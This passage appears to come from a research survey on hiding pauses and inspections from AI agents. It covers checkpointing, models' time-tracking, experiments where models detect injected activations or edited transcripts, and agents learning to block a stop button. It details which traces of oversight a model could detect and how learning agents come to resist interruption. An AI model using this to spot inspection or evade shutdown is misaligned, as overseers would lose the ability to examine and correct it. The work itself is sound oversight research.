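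They say no general solution can cover every kind of interaction with the outside world. A filter can translate a timestamp if it knows where the timestamp is and how to read it. But it could not reliably correct the word "yesterday" in an email, and it cannot make a stranger's server wait.

### What agent checkpoints preserve

Several recent systems save and restore AI agents or their sandboxes. Developers use them to recover from crashes, to let an agent try several approaches from the same point, and to train agents. These systems are not designed to hide the passage of time, so an agent restored the next morning would normally find that the date had changed.

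Inspect is software for evaluating AI models, developed by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). According to UK AISI's *Agent Checkpointing*, Inspect can save the agent's messages, selected folders in its sandbox and the history of the run. It does so only between turns and never pauses a tool call. After a crash, it restores the folders into a new sandbox. Running programs, open network connections and anything else in the old sandbox's memory are lost, and the agent has to continue without them. Inspect does not count the time between the checkpoint and the resumption towards the agent's time limit.

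How much the missing parts matter depends on the task. In *Crab*, Wu, Chang and colleagues (2026) took tasks that agents had already solved, crashed the sandbox once at a random point and restored different parts of its state. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, restoring only the conversation gave a correct result in 8% of tasks with one agent and 13% with another. Restoring the files too raised these figures to 42% and 28%. Their own system, Crab, also restores running programs when necessary and reached 100%. On SWE-bench, where agents fix reported problems in software projects, restoring the conversation and the files was enough for 100%.

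These tests replayed recorded model responses, so the agents could not react to anything that was missing. In a separate test on 50 tasks, Wu and colleagues compared replayed responses with a live model's. When they restored the conversation and the files, the live model solved 34% of the tasks, compared with 48% in the replay. They explain that an agent may notice missing state and try to correct it, which takes the run further off course. When they restored only the conversation, the live model solved 28%, compared with 6% in the replay, presumably because it could rebuild some of what it had lost.

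In *DeltaBox*, Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) save the files and the memory of running programs as a matching pair. They write that a restored program continues from the next instruction, "entirely unaware of the rollback". This is plausible for a program that uses only its own memory and the restored files, but it would not hold for one that checks a remote database, because DeltaBox restores nothing outside the sandbox.

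Both systems do most of the saving while the agent waits for the model's next response. Crab forwards the agent's request to the model, starts the checkpoint and, if necessary, holds back the response until the checkpoint is complete. Even with 96 sandboxes on one machine, at least half of the tasks had no added delay. DeltaBox needs about 11 milliseconds per checkpoint, whereas the median response times in Crab's recordings ranged from 1.8 to 3.7 seconds. A checkpoint can therefore fit into the agent's normal wait for the model, but a two-hour review by a person is too long to fit.

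An operator can also delete the sandbox between the agent's actions and rebuild it later, as the system described in *TenonAgent* (2026) does. This works only if every action starts a new program and ends it completely, and all lasting changes are in designated folders. If a task needs a background server or an open session, the system keeps the sandbox running.

### An agent in a sealed test environment

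Suppose an agent is being tested in a simulated company. It edits code in a sandbox, queries a copy of a database and receives messages from a colleague played by another model. To hide a week-long pause, an overseer has to stop the sandbox, the database and the simulated colleague at the same time, along with every clock that any of them or the harness can read. The agent's model is the easiest part to pause, since it computes nothing between calls, but the overseer has to make sure the same version is still available a week later.

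Some agent systems already have parts of such an environment. *Belayer* (2026) describes a way to recover from failures while training agents. Its sandboxes prevent agents from changing anything outside them, so recovery only has to restore the conversation and the sandbox's files and running state. *SecondChance* (2026), a test of how well agents recover from errors, restores an environment to the moment just after a mistake. Before the model can act, the test checks the restored environment, for example by comparing tool outputs and database values with the recorded ones. A simulated user replaces the real person and responds afresh each time. Commands that depend on the network can still give different results when someone replays a run.

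Saving the state can also disturb an environment that changes quickly. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that lets an agent playing video games return to earlier points. Because taking snapshots might affect the timing of the game's frames and so change the outcome, the tests included a version that took snapshots but did not let the agent use them. The agent still scored higher than with no snapshots, but the comparison does not establish whether timing or chance made the difference. To avoid such timing effects, the environment would have to stop the game's clock during each snapshot, as Emulab did for its experiments.

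If engineers built the simulated company this way, errors as small as Emulab's would probably matter little to an agent that waits seconds for each response. The hardest task may be making sure nothing is left running.

### An agent on the live internet

Suppose instead that the agent is booking a group trip on live websites and emailing the travellers when the overseer pauses it for three hours. During the pause, fares change, a reservation expires and someone writes to ask why nobody has answered. *Always-On Agents* calls effects such as payments and sent messages "external commitments", which have to stay linked to the agent's own records. If the agent has promised an answer by noon, the answer is still due at noon despite the pause.

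Freezing the sandbox's clock would make matters worse. The clock would be three hours slow after the pause, and every later pause would add to the error. Some login codes depend on the correct time, so the agent might be locked out of an account. It could also miss a check-in deadline at 13:00 because its clock read 11:00. If the overseer corrects the clock, the agent can do its work, but it can also see how long it was stopped.

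Translating the times would be far harder than it was for Emulab's file service. For the rest of the task, the filter would have to change the times in every relevant web page, email and calendar entry, and in everything the agent sends. The travellers would still receive their answers three hours late and might say so. If the overseer rewrote their messages too, that would amount to replacing part of the agent's world with a simulation.

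The overseer also cannot avoid the problem by returning the outside world to its earlier state. Planarian can reverse an agent's changes to a remote database by recording how to undo each one, and it rejects requests it cannot undo. But Guo and colleagues assume that nobody else changes the data the agent can see or modify, which can be true of a private test database but not of an airline's booking system. Planarian also tells the agent about the rollback and describes the restored state, because the agent's history may otherwise mislead it about changes that no longer exist.

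An overseer who only wants to examine the agent can use a system like Crab or DeltaBox to save a copy while the agent waits for its model to respond. The original agent keeps running, however, and may buy the tickets before anyone has finished inspecting the copy.

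## Do language-model agents notice that time has passed?

An agent on the live internet has many ways to find out that it was paused, but it may not use any of them. Researchers have tested how well language models judge durations, keep track of their own running time and recognise outdated information. The main experiments give only indirect evidence, because they did not silently pause an agent and then ask it whether it had been paused.

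### Telling time by counting tokens

A model can learn about a wait only from what arrives next, but while it writes, it could use the steady pace of its own output as a clock. Wang and colleagues call their account of this the token-time hypothesis: language models treat tokens as units of time and infer from the amount of text how long something took. As a formula,

elapsed time = number of tokens × seconds per token.

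Suppose a model generates 50 tokens per second, so a 3,000-token response takes one minute. If an overseer pauses the model for two hours halfway through, the finished response still has 3,000 tokens, and an estimate of elapsed time based on that count is still one minute. The estimate is the same however long the pause lasts, because the model generates no tokens while paused. To detect the pause, the model needs a clock reading or some other outside signal to compare with its token count.

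Even without a pause, the token count gives only a rough estimate of elapsed time. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) gives the example of 200 tokens of code, which might take 4 seconds on a data-centre processor, 8 seconds over a network connection and 20 seconds on a consumer graphics card. The model cannot observe its own speed while it writes, and some providers offer the same model at more than one speed. If a response takes twice as long as expected, the cause may be slower hardware rather than a pause.

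### Judging durations from a log

Wang and colleagues tested the hypothesis on 300 pairs of chatbot responses, each pair answering the same prompt at very different lengths. Six open models from 2024 and early 2025 had to say which response had taken longer to generate. In one version of the test, the models saw only the texts, and the prompt stated that the same system had written both at a constant speed. In other versions, they also saw a log with timestamps. Some of these logs were misleading because they gave the longer text the shorter duration, but the correct answer was still the one that followed the timestamps. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would score 50%.

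| Model | Texts only | Consistent timestamps | Misleading timestamps | Misleading timestamps and token counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 66.8 | 80.9 | 26.8 | 12.9 |
| Llama-8B | 79.7 | 76.8 | 47.7 | 16.3 |
| Llama-70B | 91.3 | 93.5 | 74.0 | 40.1 |
| Qwen-72B | 83.8 | 96.6 | 82.5 | 48.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 87.9 | 99.2 | 98.0 | 94.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 91.5 | 99.3 | 99.2 | 99.1 |

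The first column supports the token-time hypothesis, since every model did better than chance when given only the text. The last column shows how strongly some models relied on text length. Qwen-7B scored 12.9%, far below chance, so it usually chose the longer text even though the log showed that the shorter one had taken more time. These logs hardly affected the two reasoning models at the bottom.

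A misleading log has little text and a long duration, much like the log of a response that someone paused halfway through. A model that judges duration by the length of the text would miss the pause. QwQ-32B could probably detect the extra time from the log, but it had been prompted to compare the durations of other systems' responses. The test doesn't show that a model would check the timestamps of its own work unprompted, or that it would attribute a delay to a pause rather than a slow server.

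In another of their experiments, models searched a grid for a bomb while a countdown ran. QwQ-32B wrote less at each step as time ran out. The countdown fell by five seconds for every 500 tokens the model wrote. It therefore stopped whenever the model stopped, so the game could not test whether a model notices a pause.

### Estimating their own running time

Garikaparthi asked models to estimate how long their own work had taken, without giving them any timestamps. GPT-4o, from 2024, estimated 42 seconds for tasks that had taken 8. GPT-5, from 2025, estimated 32 seconds for tasks that had taken 19. In longer tasks with tools, GPT-4o estimated 30 seconds for work that had taken ten minutes. After completing two tasks, the models were hardly better at judging which had taken longer than they had been at predicting it.

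In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) ran a similar test on three models from 2026: Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Each agent completed 23 tasks and then estimated how long each one had taken. The estimates were almost exact when the agents had a tool that showed the elapsed time, and still close when they had only a transcript of their work. The transcripts contained timestamped logs and tool-call durations, and many agents searched the transcripts for clock readings.

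The estimates became much worse when the researchers removed the timestamps and other explicit time cues. Sol's typical estimate had been off by a factor of 1.07, and without the cues it was off by a factor of 5.38. For Fable and Astra, the factor rose to about 2.6. Astra at first gave no number in 29 of its 46 answers, perhaps because it recognised that it had too little evidence, and the researchers had to ask again for its best estimate.

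The missing cues may not explain the whole difference, because these transcripts also lacked the models' hidden reasoning, which left the agents less text from which to estimate the time. Most of Sol's and Astra's error came from exam questions. On the remaining tasks, the factors were 1.7 for Sol, 1.4 for Astra and 2.0 for Fable.

For a one-hour task, an error by a factor of 1.07 is about four minutes. A two-hour pause would be obvious to an agent that accurate, provided the transcript had a clock reading from each side of the pause. An error by a factor of 2.6 means estimating the hour as 23 minutes or as more than two and a half hours. With no time cues left in the transcript, a pause would not change that estimate.

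The number of events in a transcript also gives a rough measure of elapsed time. In an earlier test with Claude Code, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found a correlation of 0.91 between the number of visible events and the running time. But a pause adds no events or tokens, so neither count reflects how long it lasted.

In another test, agents had to work for a set time, from about a minute to 60 hours. Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, Sol in 39% and Fable in 4%. Fable tended to think before it first checked the clock, and counted time only from that check. When asked to spend 75 seconds on a chemistry question, it thought for ten minutes before checking the time and answered after fifteen. An agent that keeps time this way would overlook any pause before its first clock reading.

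### Acting on old information

In these tests, the researchers explicitly asked about time. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested whether models take time into account when nobody mentions it. Their dataset, TicToc, contains 1,864 conversations in 76 scenarios, ranging from archives that hardly change to stock markets. In a typical conversation, the agent looks something up or makes a booking, and the user later asks a question that depends on the result. The agent can answer from what it already knows or call a tool to check again.

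Each conversation has three versions, which differ only in how much time passes before the user's last message. For each version, at least five people judged whether the agent should check again. The researchers dropped the cases in which the judges were unsure, leaving 3,016. An agent's score is the average of its accuracy on cases where people wanted a tool call and its accuracy on cases where they wanted a direct answer. An agent that always checks therefore scores 50%, the same as one that guesses.

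The researchers tested 18 models from 2024 and 2025. Without timestamps, the three versions of a conversation are identical, so a model can't tell them apart, and the best score was just above 55%. Even with a timestamp on every message, no model scored above 65%. Most models called tools more often when they had timestamps, including in cases where people saw no need to check again.

Telling the models how much time had elapsed brought little improvement, so their difficulty was not mainly with subtracting one time from another. They often seem not to have considered the time at all. When Qwen3 models wrote out their reasoning, they mentioned a timestamp in fewer than 4% of cases. Models also called tools more often in longer conversations, with or without timestamps. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the models may judge the information's age by the number of turns, which would not reveal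 a pause.

Negotiating agents also seem to track turns better than time. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), agents almost always reached a deal when they had a limited number of turns. With a time limit instead, they often did much better if they could see how much time remained.

A low TicToc score doesn't prove that a model failed to notice the time. The score measures agreement with people about when to check again, and an agent might notice a three-hour gap but consider the old information good enough. Some errors were unrelated to time. The 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model made 61% of its unnecessary tool calls after concluding in its reasoning that it should answer directly.

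Still, the results suggest that resuming an agent without telling it about the pause is risky, because it may act on outdated information. Suppose a purchasing agent finds that a supplier has 40 units in stock, and an overseer pauses it for three hours before it places the order. When it resumes, the stock figure is still the latest result in its context, so it may promise a customer units that the supplier has since sold. An agent paused mid-task may be even more likely to make this mistake than the agents in TicToc, because it gets no new user message from which it might infer that time has passed.

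Routine restarts can create the same danger. *ResearchGym* (2026) tests agents on AI research tasks in runs of 12 to 24 hours, which crashes and network failures can interrupt. To resume a run, the harness for one of its agents reloads the transcript, removes unfinished tool calls from the end and sends a prompt to continue. The agent then carries on as if nothing had happened, although it could infer the interruption from the prompt. This is probably harmless if nothing else changes the agent's files, but an agent that trades shares could lose money by relying on a price from before the crash.

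Current agents make mistakes when their surroundings change as they work. *Words to World* (2026) includes 15 tasks with timing requirements in SimuHome, an environment that keeps changing while an agent observes and reasons. Claude Code with Anthropic's Opus 5 met all the timing requirements in 10 tasks, and Codex did so in 8 tasks with Sol and 8 with Astra. The tasks also involved scheduling future actions and checking that they had worked, so an agent could fail for reasons other than losing track of time.

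An overseer can reduce the danger by having the harness repeat recent lookups before the agent continues. But if a price has changed, the new result is itself an outside signal that time has passed. *ChronoState* (2026) explores giving a model the elapsed time through a hidden channel instead of the prompt, to help it decide whether old information is still usable. This would keep the delay out of the transcript, but it could not hide a pause from the model, because it is designed to let the model act on how much time has passed.

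### Interruptions that add text

Some researchers interrupt models partway through a task, but their interruptions add text that a silent pause would not. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu and colleagues tested three open models from 2025: Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral-Small-1.2. The models generally did better the later they were ordered to stop reasoning and answer. When the order came early on a hard problem, they often kept reasoning inside the answer, which could make it ten times as long as usual. In programming tasks, some of this reasoning appeared in code comments.

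When told to hurry, the models sometimes abandoned their reasoning almost at once, and accuracy on hard problems fell by up to 30%. When the researchers changed the problem midway, the models often doubted the change and kept working on the original version. The researchers then added a few sentences in the model's voice saying that it had verified the update. This fixed the issue on the easier math problems but only reduced it on the harder ones.

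An interruption can disrupt a model even if it contains no new information. *IHBench* (2026) tested how voice agents recover when a listener says something like "mm-hm" while they are speaking. The agent should continue from where it stopped, but OpenAI's GPT Realtime did so in only 31% of cases and the smaller GPT Realtime Mini in 7%. Some agents restarted the sentence or commented on the sound. Google's Gemini 2.5 models succeeded in 62% to 68% of cases, but the newer Gemini 3 models did so in 13% to 32%. A short notice that a pause has ended might disrupt some agents in a similar way, but voice conversations alone are not enough evidence to conclude that.

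*When Users Change Their Mind* studies web-browsing agents that are interrupted with new instructions. The researchers recorded how many actions an agent took on the user's original request, then replayed the run and inserted a new message 60% of the way through. When the message added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, completed about 50% of the tasks within ten further actions and 55% within thirty. Mistral Large 3 completed only 23% within thirty. Some of these failures may be due to the difficulty of the tasks rather than the interruption.

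### Why failing to notice does not show inability

Agents that ignore time by default can do better with the right instructions or training. Cheng and colleagues found that a brief reminder to consider the elapsed time had little or no effect on TicToc scores. A longer prompt with examples of when to check again substantially improved the scores of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, but not those of most other models. Training several small open models on part of the dataset sharply raised their scores on scenarios they had not seen. These models had received the same timestamps before training, so their earlier failure did not show that they were unable to use timestamps.

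The task can also give an agent a reason to check the clock, such as a time limit. Suppose a user asks Astra to work for one hour, and an overseer pauses it for forty minutes after the first ten. If Astra checks the clock when it resumes, it will find only ten minutes left, although it has worked for only ten. Without a time limit, Astra might never check the clock and might finish without noticing the pause.

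Some agents may look for information about their own running time without being asked. In a public investigation from September 2026, cited by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, Von Arx and colleagues reported that agents believed to come from OpenAI's internal runs used an external "heartbeat" to find out when their runs would end. An agent that monitors such a signal could also notice a gap in it, although learning when a run will end is different from detecting a past pause.

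An overseer therefore cannot assume that an agent will miss a pause just because similar agents missed earlier ones. A new model, a longer prompt or a deadline could change the result. Testers could ask agents directly about silent pauses, with and without time cues. If an agent did better than guessing without the cues, the pauses would have left some other trace that the testers had overlooked.

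## Does inspection leave traces that the model can read?

Inspecting an agent during a pause may leave traces besides the lost time, depending mainly on whether the overseer only reads the agent's state or also changes it. Reading the state does not alter the numbers the model goes on to use, but changing it does, and in several experiments models have reported such changes when researchers asked about them.

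### Reading the activations

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers that the previous layer produced, adds something to it and passes it on. An engineer can read these numbers, called activations, by attaching a hook, a small function that saves a copy of a layer's output whenever the layer runs. The next layer still receives the same numbers it would without the hook, so the model's later computations don't change.

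Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used hooks to see how two large models arrived at a "yes" or "no". They copied the activations at every layer and applied the logit lens, which uses the calculation that normally turns only the last layer's output into probabilities for the next word. The extra arithmetic used only the copies, so it did not affect the models' answers.

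Copying the numbers takes time, and a clock might reveal the delay. If an overseer saves them in a folder that a coding agent can open, the agent could find them. The overseer can avoid both problems by running the saved context through the same model on another machine.

### Questioning a copy

If an overseer questions a copy of the agent and then discards the copy, the original has no record of the interview. The overseer can ask several copies the same question in different words, and none of them will see the others' answers. If the original waits during the questioning, the only difference for it is the delay.

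An overseer can question a copy of the agent without the original being able to tell only if the copy cannot affect anything the original will later see. A copy with working tools could write to a shared notes file or send a message to a colleague, and the original might read the note or the reply. The overseer therefore has to disconnect the copy's tools or replace them with simulated ones. The copy can easily tell that someone is questioning it, because the question is in its context.

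### Rounding differences after a restart

If a provider deletes the key-value cache during a long pause and later recomputes it, the new cache can differ slightly from the old one, because computers round after each operation and the result can depend on the order of the operations. For example, suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 does the same. If it adds the two fours first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

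*The Illusion of Equivalence* (2026) compares models running with and without a reused cache. In a common 16-bit number format, the two methods add numbers in different orders, and the resulting texts diverged for every model and input tested, even when the model always chose the most probable word. With a 32-bit format, the numerical differences were at least 100 million times smaller.

A tiny numerical difference changes the text only when two candidate words are almost tied. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) compares the outputs of models running in two 16-bit formats. For 22 of 100 prompts, redoing the last step of the calculation in 32 bits at such near-ties made diverging outputs identical. An agent that resumes on different hardware might therefore choose a different word.

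The agent cannot see the word it would otherwise have chosen, and similar differences in output arise when nobody pauses it. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab attributes most of the variation in hosted models' outputs to changes in server load, in a paper quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025). A server processes several users' requests together, and the size of the batch can affect the order of the calculations. An agent that has never been paused can therefore get slightly different numbers because more people are using the server.

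Recomputation could still be a very weak clue if it happened more often after pauses than at other times. An overseer can rule this out by saving the cache along with the context and restoring it exactly.

### Adding a concept to the activations

The most common way to test whether models notice interventions is concept injection. Researchers record a model's activations while it processes a prompt about a concept, such as bread, and subtract its activations for a neutral prompt. The difference is a vector (a list of numbers) that represents bread. They then add this vector to the activations at one or more layers while the model is processing something else:

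new activations = old activations + strength × concept vector.

At a moderate strength, the model tends to talk about bread. If the strength is too high, its output becomes incoherent.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told models that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into them and asked whether they noticed one. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, two Anthropic models from 2025, detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time when the injection used the layer and strength that worked best. In one trial, Lindsey injected a vector for text in capital letters, and Opus 4.1 reported a thought related to loudness or shouting. It mentioned the injection before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the concept, so it must have relied on its activations rather than on its own text.

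The models missed most injections even though the prompt had described what to look for. Lindsey also warns that they may have made up other details in their reports. Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models he tested, did best overall, so newer models may do better.

Lindsey also tested a change to the text by inserting the word "bread" into a conversation, where it did not fit, as though Opus 4.1 had written it. In the next turn, the model said the word had been an accident. But when he also injected the concept of bread into the activations before that word, the model accepted the word as intentional. The model apparently judged whether a response was its own by comparing the response with its earlier activations.

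An overseer who rewrites a line in an agent's saved transcript could leave a similar mismatch. Recomputing the cache would not remove it, because the model would still predict a different response from the text before the edited line. A replacement that fit the conversation would presumably be harder to notice than "bread".

### An injection that remains in the cache

An overseer who changes an agent's activations during an inspection would normally stop before the agent resumes. The change could then affect the agent only through its retained state. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, tested whether a model can detect such a leftover trace. Their main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which has 64 layers. The procedure has four steps:

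1. A first message tells the model that the researchers may inject a concept, and a fixed reply follows. While the model computes the cache for both messages, the researchers add a concept vector to its middle layers.
2. They remove the vector but keep the cache.
3. A second message asks whether the model detects an injected thought in its previous message. The researchers supply the beginning of the response, "The answer is".
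4. They measure the probability that the next word is "yes".

The transcript is identical with and without an injection, and the model writes nothing while the vector is present, so any effect on the answer must come through the cache. Deleting the cache and recomputing it from the transcript without the vector would therefore remove the trace.

By default, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. The researchers then added a document to the first message. It explained how a model might get information about its earlier internal states from the cache and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With this document, the probability of "yes" was 0.8% without an injection and 39.9% with one. If half of all trials contained an injection, these answers would be right 69.6% of the time, compared with 50.1% without the document. Other texts of similar length, including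 ones about gardening and the history of introspection in psychology, raised accuracy to 57% at most.

Using the logit lens, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that after an injection, the model's probability of "yes" came close to 100% around layers 58 to 62, then fell sharply in the last few layers. A model can therefore answer "no" even though its activations contain strong evidence of the injection.

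To test whether any disturbance would make the model more likely to say "yes", the researchers replaced the concept vectors with random noise of the same overall size. On average over 16 prompts, the noise raised the probability of "yes" by 0.24 percentage points, while the concept vectors raised it by 21.1 points. The noise had a substantial effect with only one prompt, where it raised the probability by 10.9 points, compared with 45.1 for the concept vectors. This noise was presumably much larger than the rounding errors from recomputing a cache, so the model would be unlikely to report those errors as an injection.

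The injections also barely changed the model's answers to obvious questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater. But they shifted its answers to some confusing questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 points. Some of the effect may therefore come from a general change in how the model answers when it is uncertain.

The researchers also tested whether the model could identify the injected concept. They gave it a numbered list of nine concepts and a "no injection" option, shuffled the list between trials and asked for a number. They read the model's preferences among the nine concepts at layer 62. Identifying one of nine equally likely concepts takes 3.17 bits of information, where one bit is enough to choose between two. The model's preferences contained 0.61 bits about the injected concept without the explanatory document and 1.05 bits with it. The best of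 24 prompts gave 1.66 bits.

Success varied greatly between concepts. With the document, the model identified "programming" in 99.7% of cases and "truth" in 95.6%, but it also often chose these two when the researchers had injected something else. It almost never identified "cats" or "bread".

The document affected other models differently. The table shows how often their answers would be right if half of all trials contained an injection.

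| Model | Without the document | With the document |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50.1% | 69.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 88.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.2% | 37.9% |

With the document, Llama-70B said "yes" about 97% of the time when there was no injection. Its accuracy of 37.9% implies that it said "yes" only about 73% of the time when there was one. The injection therefore made it less likely to say "yes", even though "yes" was then the correct answer. Anyone who knew this could reverse its answers, taking "no" to mean an injection and "yes" to mean none, and be right about 62% of the time.

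Even a correct "yes" reveals little about the kind of intervention. In some trials, the researchers told Qwen2.5-Coder-32B that they had fine-tuned it (trained it further) to favour a concept, when they had actually injected one. With the explanatory document, its accuracy was 84%, higher than when they described the injection correctly.

### Training a model to detect injections

Training can make models much better at detecting injections. Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned seven models on 500 concepts and tested them on 121 others. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 7.9% of injections before training and 95.5% afterwards. It also named the correct concept in 71.2% of cases and gave no false alarms. The two weakest models reached 43.3% and 50.0%.

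Rivera and Africa explain why models can learn to detect injections, using a calculation similar to the one for detecting a pause from a clock. An injection shifts the model's activations in a particular direction, and the shift is easier to detect when it is large compared with the ordinary variation between prompts in that direction. Stronger injections should therefore be easier to detect. A fine-tuned version of Google's Gemma 2 9B detected almost no injections at strengths below 1 but more than 90% at strength 2.

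The fine-tuned models learned to detect only some kinds of change. Gemma correctly rejected random noise in 94% of trials. Rivera and Africa also tested it with concept vectors computed by other methods and scaled to the same size. Gemma detected at least 89% of injections when these vectors pointed in nearly the same direction as those used in training, but at most 9% when they pointed in very different directions. An agent trained this way could therefore miss an unfamiliar kind of intervention.

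The training also made Gemma worse at other tasks. Its score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. The Qwen models lost less of their general ability.

### How detection works inside a model

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) examines how models detect injections without being specifically trained to. Most of the experiments used Gemma 3 27B. Its base version, trained only to continue text, reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. The two rates differed reliably only after further training.

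The researchers compared successive versions of another model, OLMo, to find out which stage of training produced the ability. It appeared after the model was trained on pairs of better and worse responses. Training on examples of good responses alone did not produce it. The ability still appeared when the researchers left out any one type of data, so the pairs did not have to cover any particular subject.

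In Gemma, the researchers traced detection to two groups of features (patterns of activity inside the network). "Gate" features make the model answer "no" by default. Soon after an injection, many "evidence carrier" features become more active, each responding to changes in a particular direction. Together they suppress the gates, so the model can answer "yes". When the researchers reset the most important gates to their normal activity during injections, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%.

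A simpler explanation would be that some concept vectors point in a direction that makes the model say "yes" to questions. To test this, the researchers took pairs of concepts that the model detected easily. They injected the difference between the two vectors, then the same difference in the opposite direction. If a single direction produced "yes", at most one of these injections should have triggered a report. Both did in 23.3% of the pairs.

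A model's learned tendency to refuse requests can also hide its ability to detect injections. When the researchers removed the activation pattern associated with refusal, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. A low detection rate in an ordinary model may therefore understate how well it could detect injections after small changes to its training.

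The prompts in most of these experiments helped the models by explaining that injections were possible. When the prompt asked only whether the model noticed anything unusual, Gemma and the larger Qwen3-235B detected fewer injections and gave more false alarms. An agent resuming work after an inspection would normally not be asked whether it noticed anything at all.

### Does the model recognise an intervention or only an anomaly?

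Lederman and Mahowald argue that models can detect that something unusual has happened without identifying what it was. They injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported up to 53.9% of the injections but named the correct concept in at most 13.9% of cases. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". If the model had partly recognised the injected concepts, its wrong guesses should have been related to them.

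Other experiments also separated detecting an injection from naming the concept. When the researchers replaced the model's earlier "Ok" with the name of the injected concept, the model became much better at naming the concept but only somewhat better at detecting the injection. When they stopped injecting before the model began its answer, it detected about as many injections as before, but it mentioned the correct concept less often when the injection had been at later layers. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model first registers an anomaly and then guesses its content. Continued injection makes the correct guess more likely by pushing the model towards words about the concept.

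Some reports of injection may not reflect detection. During injections at one setting, Qwen said in 29% of cases that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it also reported injections in another model about as often as in itself. Lederman and Mahowald therefore concentrated on the layers where Qwen reported injections in itself clearly more often than in another model.

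They had interpreted this difference as evidence that the model has direct access to its internal states. They are no longer confident in that, because the prompt about the other model was longer, and a similarly long prompt about Qwen itself also reduced the number of reports.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question whether models detect interventions or just notice that something is unusual. If an experiment includes only normal trials and injections, which change the model's activations, a model could succeed either way. They added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a certain concept, but no one altered its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported these as injections too. Even when the researchers offered "manipulated prompt" as a separate answer, the models could not reliably distinguish manipulated prompts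 from injections.

Singh and colleagues conclude that such reports may come from a general sensitivity to irregularity. They point out that a simple rule could detect injections by checking whether the activations exceed a certain size, without representing anything about the model's own thoughts. They do not claim that models cannot introspect, and they expect that training could teach models to distinguish injections from manipulated prompts.

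Pearson-Vogel and colleagues reply that sensing an anomaly could not by itself help a model choose the right number from a shuffled list of concepts. But they accept that the injected concept may persist in the cache and influence the choice without the model recognising it as injected. This influence and anomaly detection could together explain all their results. They also note that an unusual prompt changes a model's activations, so a model that mistakes the prompt for an injection may have access to its internal states but be wrong about the cause. They have not tested whether the signal they found can distinguish unusual prompts from injections.

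*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also presents evidence that models detect an injection and name the concept through largely separate processes, which supports part of Lederman and Mahowald's argument. This evidence does not settle whether detection responds specifically to interventions, because the detection circuit could also react to other anomalies.

What else can trigger a report matters more to an overseer than whether this counts as introspection. Suppose an overseer changes the activations in one of every 1,000 steps of an agent's work. If the agent detected these changes as well as Qwen2.5-Coder-32B did with the explanatory document, it would report 39.9% of them and give false alarms in 0.8% of other steps. Only about 5% of its reports would then be correct, and the proportion would be even lower if strange web pages or documents also triggered reports. Even if the agent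 had good evidence that something was unusual, it might have little evidence that an overseer had caused it.

In these experiments, the model responded to a change in the numbers it used, which does not show that it can detect a pause or passive reading. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues read the model's internal probabilities both with and without an injection, so the reading cannot explain why its answers differed.

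## Does hiding interruptions stop a learning agent from resisting them?

An agent that learns while it works can come to resist interruptions without noticing any. The agents in the previous sections mostly kept the same parameters throughout a task. A reinforcement learning agent instead tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one and adjusts its policy to collect more reward over time. If interruptions reduce the reward, the learning algorithm can adjust the policy to favor actions that avoid them.

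### How an agent can learn to block a stop button

*Enter the Matrix* (Riedl and Harrison, 2017) describes how a robot can learn to resist interruption. The robot earns reward for doing its task, and a person sometimes presses a button to stop it from doing something dangerous. The robot occasionally takes a random action to see whether it leads to more reward. In one trial, a random action happens to block the way to the button. Nobody can stop the robot, so the trial lasts longer and the robot earns more reward. From then on, it may prefer to block the button.

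A robot can learn to avoid interruptions without knowing that there is a button. It might lock a door at random and get more reward in those trials because a person outside couldn't come in and stop it, even if it has no information about that person. Hiding the button from the robot's sensors therefore doesn't solve the problem. Riedl and Harrison also consider giving the robot extra reward to make up for each interruption, but the right amount is hard to calculate. If it is too low, the robot still gets more reward by disabling the button.

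A robot can learn to avoid pauses if they reduce its reward, but not every pause does. Suppose a robot is training in a simulator, and an overseer freezes the whole simulator for an hour between two steps. The robot goes through the same steps and earns the same rewards as it would have without the pause, so it learns nothing from the pause. But if each trial ends at a fixed time of day, the robot loses an hour's worth of reward, and any action that happens to prevent pauses will seem valuable to it.

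### Moving the agent into a simulation

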